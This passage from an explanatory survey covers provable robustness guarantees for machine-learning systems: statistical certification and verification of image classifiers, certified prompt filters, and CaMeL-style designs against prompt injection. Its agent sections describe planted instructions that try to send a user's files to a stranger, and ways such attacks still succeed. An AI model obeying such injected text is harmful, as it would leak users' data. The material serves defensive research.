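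They begin with a particular attack program, which has settings such as the number of steps it runs. For settings $\lambda$, the adversarial risk $R_\lambda$ is the probability that the model labels a random image correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The maximum risk $R^*$ is the value of $R_\lambda$ at the settings that are worst for the model. The total amount by which the attack may change an image, called its budget, stays fixed. A model is $(\alpha, \zeta)$-safe if it passes a test for which

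$$P(\text{the test declares } R^* \leq \alpha \mid R^* > \alpha) \leq \zeta.$$

$\alpha$ is the share of successful attacks one will tolerate, and $\zeta$ limits the chance that a model that exceeds this share passes.

The test starts by assuming that the model is unsafe, i.e. that $R^* > \alpha$, and looks for strong evidence against this. The tester attacks $n$ images that played no part in training and records the share $\hat{R}$ of successful attacks. From this the tester calculates a p-value, which limits the probability of seeing so few successes if the model really were unsafe. One of the two formulas that Feng and colleagues use for it is

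$$p = \exp\left(-n\left[\hat{R}\ln\frac{\hat{R}}{\alpha} + (1-\hat{R})\ln\frac{1-\hat{R}}{1-\alpha}\right]\right),$$

and they take whichever formula gives the smaller value. The tester repeats this for different settings of the attack and keeps the largest p-value. The model passes if this is at most $\zeta$.

The paper's experiments use $n = 1{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\zeta = 0.05$. If the worst settings succeed on 70 images, the p-value is below 0.004 and the model passes. If they succeed on 90, the p-value is about 0.4 and the model fails, even though 9% is less than the permitted 10%. With 90 successes, a sample of 1,000 is too small to rule out a true share above 10%.

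Trying every combination of settings would take too long, so Feng and colleagues use a search that picks promising settings based on earlier results. Because the search may miss the worst settings, the formal guarantee requires a threshold somewhat stricter than $\zeta$. In one check on 100 combinations, the search gave a higher p-value than trying them all did, which is an error on the cautious side.

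Researchers tested nine image classifiers on 1,000 photographs. Larger models were generally safer than smaller ones of the same type. Vision transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to each other, were safer than older convolutional networks, which build up from local features. Training on attacked images made models safer but considerably less accurate on ordinary photographs. All the models became harder to certify as the attack budget grew.

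These comparisons are useful, but the certificate is much weaker than a proof for all of $A_k$. It covers one attack program with a range of settings, so a better program might succeed more often with changes of the same size. A model can also pass even if the attack works on several images in a hundred, and an attacker can look for those images. A model that fails the test may still be safe, because the method limits only the chance of passing a bad model. The usefulness floor matters here too, because a classifier that gives every photograph the same label has zero risk.

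### How far verification reaches

The best evidence on what verifiers can do comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the verifier has to prove the property or produce a counterexample. Researchers and companies propose sets of related instances, called benchmarks, and the entrants vote on which to include in the main part of the competition, the regular track. The organisers run all the verifiers on rented computers of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. Several verifiers incurred that penalty in 2026.

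The 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. The networks included image classifiers, controllers for aircraft and drones, a malware detector and a program that estimates when aircraft parts will wear out. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 instances, or 94%. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came second with 3,108.

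An instance counts as solved if the tool either proves the property or finds a counterexample. The winner found counterexamples in 1,182 of its solved instances and proved the property in the other 1,982, or 59% of all instances. The table shows its results on seven of the benchmarks, using figures from Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Not solved |
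|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Malware detection | 102,000–1.5 million | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs, 100 labels (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, 200 labels (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
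| Photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs, such as the positions and speeds of two aircraft. When researchers first tried to verify them, some instances took days and others never finished. In 2026 three verifiers solved all 186 instances with a limit of about two minutes per instance. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses linear bounds without branching, proved 54 of the 139 properties that the winner proved, which gives an idea of what branching adds.

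Progress from year to year is harder to measure because the benchmarks change. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the 2025 winner, an earlier version of the same program, solved 2,575 instances. The regular track that year had only 16 benchmarks, so the totals are not comparable. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which had 200 instances in both years, the number the program solved rose from 129 to 160.

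Larger networks are not always harder to verify. VGG16 is about 1,800 times as large as the bigger of the two vision transformers, yet the winning verifier proved all 18 of the VGG16 properties and only 123 of the transformers' 200. Some VGG16 instances allow a change to just one pixel, and the VGG16 time limits averaged 20 minutes, compared with 100 seconds for the transformers. The transformer benchmark also excludes instances that a simple method could prove. Transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLU, and these are harder to enclose between straight lines. The competition's transformers have only two or three layers and label about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances, but the benchmark excludes most cases with counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go undetected.

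Developers can train networks specifically to be easy to certify, but this makes them much less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with some of the best methods available and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. On CIFAR-10, whose images have ten possible labels, one network labelled 83.54% of unaltered images correctly. For 66.04% of the images, the verifier proved that the label was correct and that changes of up to $2/255$ would not alter it. For changes of up to $8/255$, about 3% of the brightness range, the same type of network labelled 57.19% of unaltered images correctly, and the provable share was 35.49%.

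A wider version of the first network was more accurate on unaltered images, at 85.37%, but had a provable share of only 60.28%. It may not be less robust, because the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 14.33% of images, compared with 6.58% for the narrower network. The wider network's true share could be as high as 74.61%, more than the narrower network could reach. Ladner and colleagues report that timeouts limited verification for all six classifiers, with 2,994 in 60,000 attempts.

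The most capable AI systems are far larger than any of these networks. Their developers mostly don't publish parameter counts, but Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer in the competition. Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion parameters for each piece of text it processes, but even this is more than 200 times the size of VGG16. Randomized smoothing avoids following bounds through so many layers, but it requires running the model many times, at least 688 for one certified answer in the example with a radius of 1.16.

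## Guarantees for systems built on language models

To certify a chatbot the way researchers certify image classifiers, a verifier would need a set of altered inputs and a specification of acceptable answers. Nobody has a satisfactory version of either for ordinary language, so even a verifier fast enough for a model with a trillion parameters could not certify a chatbot this way.

For images, a guarantee covers every picture within a fixed distance of the original. Text has no agreed measure of a small change in meaning. Replacing "now" with "not" changes one letter and can reverse an instruction, while translating a message into French changes nearly every word and preserves its meaning. Attackers also may not want to keep their changes small. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues point out that someone who wants a forbidden answer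 from a chatbot doesn't need to hide the change from people, and can add more text than the original request contained.

The specification for an image classifier is the correct label. For a chatbot it might be "no answer is harmful", but "harmful" has no formal definition. For example, the lethal dose of a common painkiller is useful for a nurse to know but dangerous to tell someone in despair. Verification would require a rule that sorts every possible answer into harmful or harmless, and the usual substitute is another trained classifier.

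### Certified text filters

Kumar and colleagues worked around these difficulties by certifying a filter that checks each prompt before it reaches the chatbot. Their method, erase-and-check, covers attacks that add tokens (words or parts of words) to a harmful prompt. In the simplest case, where the attacker adds tokens at the end, the method runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

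Suppose the harmful prompt is $P$ and the attacker adds a string $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens. One of the shortened versions is then exactly $P$, so

$$\text{the filter flags } P \;\text{ and }\; |\alpha| \leq d \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \text{erase-and-check blocks } P + \alpha.$$

The argument holds whichever tokens the attacker chooses, so the certified detection rate is the rate at which the filter flags unaltered harmful prompts. On the test set, this was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a smaller classifier trained for the purpose.

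The method can raise false alarms, because a shortened version of a harmless prompt may look harmful. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" becomes "How do I kill a Python". With $d = 20$, the Llama 2 version labelled 97% of harmless prompts correctly. The smaller classifier, whose training included shortened harmless prompts, labelled 98% correctly.

Computing time is a bigger problem. Defending against tokens added at the end requires 21 checks when $d = 20$. If the attacker can insert one block anywhere in a message of 120 tokens, the number rises to a couple of thousand. If the added tokens can be scattered, it exceeds $10^{22}$.

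"Harmful" here still means whatever the filter flags, so the certificate covers a reworded request only if the filter recognises the new wording.

Later certificates cover other changes. Huang and colleagues and Abad Rocamora and colleagues certified classifiers against edited words and characters. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) covers poisoned data, certifying a classifier that learns image categories from their names and a few examples. The classifier discards the examples nearest to and farthest from a new image, then averages the remaining distances, so a few poisoned examples cannot move the average far. With three poisoned examples, 92% of its answers on one set of photographs were provably correct, compared with 70% for an earlier method. All these programs choose from a fixed set of labels, unlike a chatbot, which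 composes its answer.

### A fixed plan and labelled data

Another approach is to prove guarantees about the software around the language model rather than about the model itself. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents the best-known example, CaMeL, which protects agents against instructions hidden in the emails, files and web pages they read. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design with an example in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address.

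Suppose the notes and the document both contain a planted instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads the notes also chooses the next action, so it may follow the instruction.

CaMeL divides the work between two models. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that reads the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document, and sends it to that address. The privileged model finishes this program before anything opens the notes and never reads the planted instruction, so the instruction cannot add a step.

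An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the plan. It calls the quarantined model, which has no access to tools, to extract the name and address from the notes. The interpreter attaches the document to the email without showing the document's contents to the privileged model, so the instruction inside the document has no effect on the plan.

The planted text in the notes can still make the quarantined model return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. The plan would then run as written but send the document to the wrong person. To prevent this, the interpreter labels every piece of data with its source and the people who may read it. Derived data inherit these labels, so the extracted address carries the labels of the notes. Before each action, the interpreter checks the policy for the tool being used. For email, the policy might require a recipient the user already trusts.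 The stranger's address would fail this check, so the interpreter would block the email or ask the user to approve it.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the property that comes from the fixed plan control-flow integrity. Let $u$ be the user's request, $\pi(u)$ the plan made from it, and $D$ the set of everything that untrusted sources could contain. Then

$$\forall d \in D: \quad \text{actions}(u, d) \in \text{paths}(\pi(u)).$$

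Whatever the notes contain, the agent takes a sequence of actions that the plan already allowed. $D$ includes every text anyone could write, so the property needs no measure of distance. It also needs no definition of "harmful", because it only concerns which tools run and in what order. A guarantee against "every attack" is therefore achievable for a class of attacks on language-model systems, though the specification is much narrower than "the assistant behaves well".

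### Machine-checked successors

Debenedetti and colleagues did not formally prove that CaMeL's labels work, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies gaps. In some programs, a secret could influence a value without passing on its label. CaMeL also retries failed plans in a loop outside the part of the system that tracks labels, and these retries could leak a secret bit by bit.

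Garby and colleagues designed a programming language for agents in which such leaks cannot occur, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. They proved a form of noninterference, meaning that if two runs differ only in their secret data, every public output has the same probability in both, leaving aside runs that never finish. The same reasoning shows that untrusted data cannot influence trusted values unless the program explicitly endorses that data. A reviewer can see where a program does this. The theorem holds for every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running.

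Noninterference would forbid some useful behaviour. For example, a calendar assistant has to reveal private data to tell people when its user is free. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore compares an agent with a hypothetical twin that runs the same plan but never follows instructions in untrusted content. The agent is secure if an attacker can't learn anything from it that they couldn't learn from the twin. An agent that reveals the calendar in response to an injected request passes this test, because the attacker could have learned the same thing from the twin by sending a genuine meeting request. It fails if an injected request gets it to reveal a password reset code, since the twin wouldn't have revealed the code.

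Dongol's main theorem is that every plan is secure in this sense if the software revokes every tool that an injection could call by the time the agent first sees untrusted content, and never restores those tools. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single action and that the times when the model obeys injections are fixed in advance. The attacker sees the agent's messages but not their timing. The proofs take up about 31,600 lines, and Dongol checked them with the program Isabelle/HOL. Software that blocks every action is trivially secure, so, as Dongol notes, somebody must check separately whether the agent completes its tasks.

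CaMeL checks each action just before it happens, which can be late in a long task. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, added a program that examines the whole plan before any tool runs. One of their rules for a banking agent is

$$\mathbf{AG}\,(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})).$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path through the plan", and "tainted" means derived from untrusted data. If a plan can violate a rule, the checker returns the offending path and the privileged model tries to repair the plan. The checker simplifies loops, which may make it reject some safe plans but does not make it miss violations.

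The guarantee can fail when agents delegate work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, in which text from a database reached the last agent as part of its instructions. The first two agents treated the text as untrusted data, but the last one treated it as a request from its user. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy with more than one agent and at least one untrusted source lacks control-flow integrity as a whole. Their repair sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the repair. The system with CaMeL on each agent still had the flaw, even though few attacks succeeded.

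### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for these designs, gives agents everyday jobs in settings such as banking and email, with and without planted instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later reruns have been less favourable. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but solved only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, solved 59 but did not stop every attack.

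*Kairos* (2026) presents a design that can hold back an action's effects while the agent carries on with the task, and also tests it on AgentDyn, a set of more open-ended tasks. The table gives those results and the banking results of Garby and colleagues, whose agent is called Randori.

| Tasks | Defence | Ordinary tasks solved | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo banking | CaMeL with policies | 37.5% | 0 of 231 | Garby and colleagues |
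| AgentDojo banking | CaMeL, fixed plan only | 66.7% | 1 of 240 | Garby and colleagues |
| AgentDojo banking | Randori | 75.0% | 2 of 432 | Garby and colleagues |
| AgentDyn | None | 53.3% | 37.8% | *Kairos* |
| AgentDyn | Kairos | 51.7% | 1.7% | *Kairos* |

The banking figures are for agents running on GPT-5.2 and rest on only 16 tasks, each tried three times, so the differences in tasks solved are uncertain. Still, CaMeL completed far fewer tasks with the policies, which stopped hardly any further attacks. Garby and colleagues explain that about two thirds of the benchmark's combinations of task and attack require an action that would never appear in the plan, so the fixed plan defeats them without any policy. A real attacker would concentrate on the other third, so the policies are probably more useful than the benchmark results suggest.

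With Kairos, the agent remained nearly as useful as the undefended agent in ordinary conditions, but under attack it completed 37.1% of tasks, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent.

Fixed plans are harder to write for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because what will appear there is not known in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the privileged model write plans with many alternative branches. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five in AgentDojo, and the agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. False information on the screen could still steer the agent into the wrong branch, such as one leading to a malicious website. This did not break control-flow integrity, because every action was in the plan.

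### What these designs leave unprotected

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a contract, and the contract contains text that misleads the quarantined model. The summary may then be false, and no policy stops it because the agent is following its plan to show the user a summary. Tallam and Miller, who work for the security company SentinelAI, note in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) that CaMeL doesn't inspect the final answer. The answer may even repeat the planted instruction to a person who then carries it out. Tallam and Miller propose an additional check on answers, but that check would itself rely on a fallible classifier.

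CaMeL also trusts the user. If the user asks for help with a fraud, the privileged model receives this as a legitimate request, and the main obstacle is whatever refusal training the model has received.

Some tasks require the agent to trust a document. Both successful attacks on Randori involved a request to read a file and make the payment it described, after an attacker had replaced the file. Software that tracks sources can block or allow all payments based on files, but it cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one. In CaMeL, a similar request to follow a file's instructions led the privileged model to write a plan that could call any tool the file named. The formula for control-flow integrity still held, but only because the plan allowed almost anything.

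Information can also leak through timing. Dongol analyses an assistant that sends only messages whose exact wording the user has approved. The assistant is secure against an attacker who only reads the messages, but an attacker who also sees when they arrive can learn something about the user's private data.

Finally, someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can do this. If the software asks for approval too often, users may start approving every request without reading it.

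### How well current models resist attack

The evidence on how language models themselves behave comes from tests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden, and CaMeL offers no protection against jailbreaks written by the user. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

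A newer model can be worse in some respects. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although safety instructions in its chat application improved the results.

Resistance to prompt injection has also increased. The Decoder reports results from a test by the security firm Gray Swan that allows 15 attempts per attack. The success rate was 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. No attack succeeded against browser agents running on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence.

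The setting can matter more than the model. VentureBeat describes tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and has since replaced. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts at prompt injection failed. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards reduced that chance to 57.1%. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one success in 200 would have been practically certain. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder to attack than others, which the average success rate doesn't show. The setting also mattered in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026),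 attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, while those that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

Fixed tests can also overstate how well a defence resists an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes tactics to get past it. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

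People sometimes disagree about whether an attack has succeeded. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and that the company replied that it was not a real one. Such a dispute is hard to settle without an exact specification of what the model must never produce.

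## From one threat class to all of them

Proofs against separate threat classes combine into a proof against all of them if they apply to the same system. A spam filter that provably resists misspellings and inserted words separately will resist any spammer who uses only one of these methods. But researchers usually build a different system for each proof. Training a classifier to be provably robust to one kind of change can make it less robust to another, and a defence against one risk can make a different risk worse.

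### Converting certificates between norms

The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers, because their threat classes have exact definitions that can be compared mathematically. A norm measures the size of a change $\delta$ to an image. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, the $\ell_2$ norm is the distance used in randomized smoothing, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs. An attacker limited to a small $\ell_\infty$ norm can alter every pixel slightly, while one limited by the $\ell_1$ norm may do better to alter a few pixels a lot.

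For an image that consists of $d$ numbers,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\leq\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\leq\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

A certificate for an $\ell_2$ radius of $r$ therefore also guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $r/\sqrt{d}$. A 32-by-32 colour image contains 3,072 numbers, so an $\ell_2$ certificate of 0.5 guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{3072}} \approx 0.0090 \approx \frac{2.3}{255}.$$

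Reaching the usual $\ell_\infty$ target of $8/255$ by converting an $\ell_2$ guarantee would take an $\ell_2$ radius of about 1.74. The conversion loses more as images get larger.

Converting in the other direction loses even more. An $\ell_\infty$ certificate of $8/255$ guarantees an $\ell_2$ radius of only $8/255$ (about 0.03, a sixteenth of 0.5), because an attacker can put the whole $\ell_2$ perturbation into a single input value.

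A developer who wants both guarantees at useful sizes therefore needs two certificates, and with randomized smoothing may also need two systems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that Gaussian noise naturally gives $\ell_2$ certificates, while other kinds of noise suit other norms. Changing the noise changes the smoothed classifier, so a certificate for one version does not apply to the other.

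### Why robustness to one change can exclude robustness to another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in a simple setting no classifier can resist both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. It has one strong feature $x_0$, which equals $y$ with some fixed probability and $-y$ otherwise, and $d$ weak features

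$$x_1, \ldots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\, 1), \qquad \eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}.$$

A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but a classifier that adds up all the weak features can be very accurate. With $\alpha = 2$ and $d = 10{,}000$, $\eta$ is 0.02 and this classifier is right 97.7% of the time.

An $\ell_\infty$ attacker who can change every feature by $2\eta = 0.04$ can make all the weak features look like they came from the opposite label, but can hardly affect the strong feature. An $\ell_1$ attacker whose changes can total at most 2 can flip the strong feature, but can't shift all the weak ones by 0.04, because that would require a total change of 400.

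Suppose the $\ell_\infty$ attacker starts with an example labelled $+1$ and shifts its weak features, while the $\ell_1$ attacker starts with an example labelled $-1$ and flips its strong feature. Both results have a strong feature that indicates $+1$ and weak features that indicate $-1$, and their probability distributions are identical. A classifier cannot distinguish them, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Its average error across the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

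Tramèr and Boneh proved a nearly identical result for $\ell_\infty$ noise and small rotations or shifts. They point out that real data is far more complicated than the theorem assumes, so the result does not show that the trade-off is unavoidable in practice.

Their experiments did find a trade-off, though a milder one. They trained classifiers on attacked CIFAR-10 photographs. A classifier trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks labelled 71.0% of images correctly under such attacks, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose between $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ for each image. Another classifier, trained on whichever attack was worse for each image, reached 61.1% against the same attacker. The best classifier for $\ell_1$ alone reached 66.2% under $\ell_1$ attacks, so without a trade-off a single model could have matched that figure against both.

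Results were worse on handwritten digits. The researchers trained a classifier against $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks together, and it seemed to resist all three. But the training had only made the attack programs it used fail to find errors that other programs could find, and those other programs cut the classifier's accuracy to about 50%. All these figures measure accuracy under particular attacks, so the share of images with a proof could not be higher.

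Tramèr and Boneh note that combining two classifiers, each robust to one kind of change, may produce a system robust to neither. An $\ell_\infty$ attack fools one classifier, an $\ell_1$ attack fools the other, and the system has no way to determine which is right. It could decline to answer whenever they disagree. Then, if each classifier has a certificate for an image under its own norm, and both certified labels are correct, neither attack could produce a wrong answer. But either attack could make the system decline, which may be all the attacker wants.

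Filters in front of a chatbot combine more easily, because a prompt that one filter blocks stays blocked when the developer adds others. But their false alarms add up. If 50 filters each pass 98% of harmless prompts and err independently, together they pass only about 36%.

Even defenses against different strengths of the same attack conflict. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) reports that a classifier trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes of $1/255$ correctly classified 86.8% of CIFAR-10 images under attacks of that size, but only 20.5% at $8/255$. Training at $8/255$ raised accuracy under the stronger attack to 43.1%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 93.1% to 84.1%. A proof at $8/255$ also covers $1/255$, so the standard is still coherent, but the conflict makes the system less useful.

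Hou and Liu built a single network with an extra input for the expected strength of the attack. It did about as well as the specialised networks or slightly better, with accuracy of 87.5% at $1/255$ and 45.2% at $8/255$. But someone has to set that input correctly. When it was set for no attack, accuracy at $8/255$ was 11.7%. An operator who doesn't know how strong an attack will be can leave the input at $8/255$, but this lowers accuracy on unaltered images by about six percentage points.

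### Training one network for several certificates

The same trade-off is sharper in certified accuracy (the share of test images that a network provably classifies correctly under any allowed perturbation) than in measured accuracy. In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) trained networks to be certifiable for only one norm and then tried to certify them for others. On CIFAR-10, the network trained for $\ell_\infty$ had a certified accuracy of 6.0% for $\ell_2$, and the one trained for $\ell_2$ had 0% for $\ell_\infty$.

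Their method, CURE, trains one network for both norms. It calculates interval bounds for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ changes to each image and trains on whichever gives the worse result. For images on which the network is already certified robust, it also penalises differences between the two sets of bounds, so that improving robustness for one norm is less likely to reduce it for the other. CURE also adds ordinary training, but keeps only the adjustments that point in roughly the same direction as those from robust training. The researchers trained some networks this way from the start, and retrained a network already trained for $\ell_\infty$ for a fifth as many rounds.

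| Training | Unaltered images | $\ell_\infty$ up to 8/255 | $\ell_2$ up to 0.5 | $\ell_1$ up to 1.0 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| $\ell_2$ only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| CURE from the start | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| CURE on the $\ell_\infty$ network | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

The last column is the one that matters for universal robustness, and CURE raised the figure there from 3.5% to 29.3%. (The 25.8% in the paper's abstract is the difference between the two.) But retraining lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered images to 40.2%. On handwritten digits, certified accuracy for all three norms rose from 38.5% to 70.5%.

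The last column also depends on how far the certified images overlap. If two certificates each hold for 90% of images, both may hold together for as few as 80%, and ten such certificates may have no image in common. The retrained CURE network avoids most of this loss. Even with complete overlap it could have reached only 30.2%, and it reached 29.3%, so the three certificates cover almost the same images. Tramèr and Boneh noticed the same pattern in measured accuracy, with their jointly trained classifiers resisting either every kind of attack or none for most images.

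CURE also helped against some changes it was not trained on, but Jiang and colleagues do not claim universal robustness. They tried the method on BERT, a language model from 2018, to classify the sentiment of short texts. Fully certifying such a model isn't feasible yet, so they measured its accuracy under attack, which was 28.4% against one program that replaces words and 17.6% against another.

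### Attacks that mix two kinds of change

A network with certificates for two threat classes may still fail against an attacker who combines a little of each. Let $A_1$ be the set of slightly noisy versions of an image and $A_2$ the set of slightly rotated ones. An image with half the permitted noise and half the permitted rotation is usually in neither set, so neither proof covers it.

Whether mixing two classes of attack helps the attacker depends on the classes. Suppose both are kinds of noise and the classifier is linear, so its score is a weighted sum of the input numbers. Half the noise then has half the effect on the score, so half of one kind plus half of the other cannot do more damage than the worse of the two at full strength. Tramèr and Boneh proved that the same is true of any other split. They also proved that in their simple setting, mixing noise with rotation gives a stronger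 attack than either alone, even against a linear classifier.

Their CIFAR-10 networks behaved similarly. When the attacker could mix $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ noise instead of choosing one, accuracy fell from 61.1% to 58.0%. When the attacker could mix $\ell_\infty$ noise and rotation, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

To cover mixtures, a developer has to add them to the list $K$ as threat classes of their own. The 23 numbered attacks in the 2025 NIST taxonomy form 253 pairs and over eight million combinations of two or more. For a given system, many of these make no sense, but someone has to work out which ones do.

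### Defences that worsen other risks

Most listed risks differ from each other more than noise and rotation do. One is membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. If the data came from a clinic for one illness, finding that the person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

Adversarial training, which means training on attacked examples, can make membership inference easier. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that all six tested methods for training robust classifiers left the model more open to membership inference than ordinary training did. A likely reason is that these methods train the model to keep its answer the same for inputs close to each training example. The model usually does this better around examples it was trained on than around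 new ones, and an attacker can use the difference to tell which examples were in the training data.

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), look for a general explanation of such side effects. They suggest that the main causes are overfitting, when a model does much better on its training data than on new data, and memorization of individual records. For a record with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, they measure memorization as

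$$\Pr[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr[f_{-i}(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $f$ is a model trained on all the data and $f_{-i}$ is one trained without that record. A value near 1 means that the model gets the record right only because it has seen it. To predict a side effect, one asks whether a defence changes something that influences overfitting or memorization, such as how much the model's behaviour differs between groups of people, and then whether some other attack depends on it. The researchers used this approach to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and experiments confirmed both.

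If they are right about the causes, defending against more kinds of change may increase the privacy risk. The classifiers that Tramèr and Boneh trained against two kinds of attack labelled every training image correctly, but at most about two thirds of new images under attack. They suspected that the networks had memorized the training images because they couldn't learn features that resisted both attacks.

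Defenses can also have helpful side effects. Differentially private training adds noise so that removing any one record would hardly change the resulting model. It is meant to protect the privacy of the people in the data, but it also limits how much damage a few poisoned records can do.

### Defences that undo each other

Adding a second defence can disable the first. To recognise stolen copies of a model, a company may watermark it by training it to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs. Differentially private training is designed to keep a handful of records from having much influence on the model, so it tends to erase the watermark.

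In *Conflicting Interactions among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2023) studied how methods of proving ownership interact with private training and with defences against altered inputs. Several pairs conflicted, and adjusting the settings did not produce a good compromise. Redesigning the ownership check resolved the conflict with private training but not the conflict with defences against altered inputs.

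Testing every combination takes a lot of work, so Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, looked for a rule that predicts conflicts. They considered eight types of defence and found no published research on 14 of the 28 possible pairs. The simplest existing rule is that two defences work together exactly when a developer applies them at different stages (before, during or after training). This naive rule misses the conflict between watermarks and private training, because the watermark is added to the data before training and the privacy protection is applied during it.

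Their own rule, Def\Con, asks how the defences work:

1. If both defences act at the same stage, they conflict when the second one changes the whole model or the whole dataset, because it then overwrites what the first one did.
2. If they act at different stages, they conflict when the first relies on a weakness that the second removes. A watermark relies on the model's ability to learn a hidden response to certain inputs, for example, and defences against poisoned data try to remove such responses.

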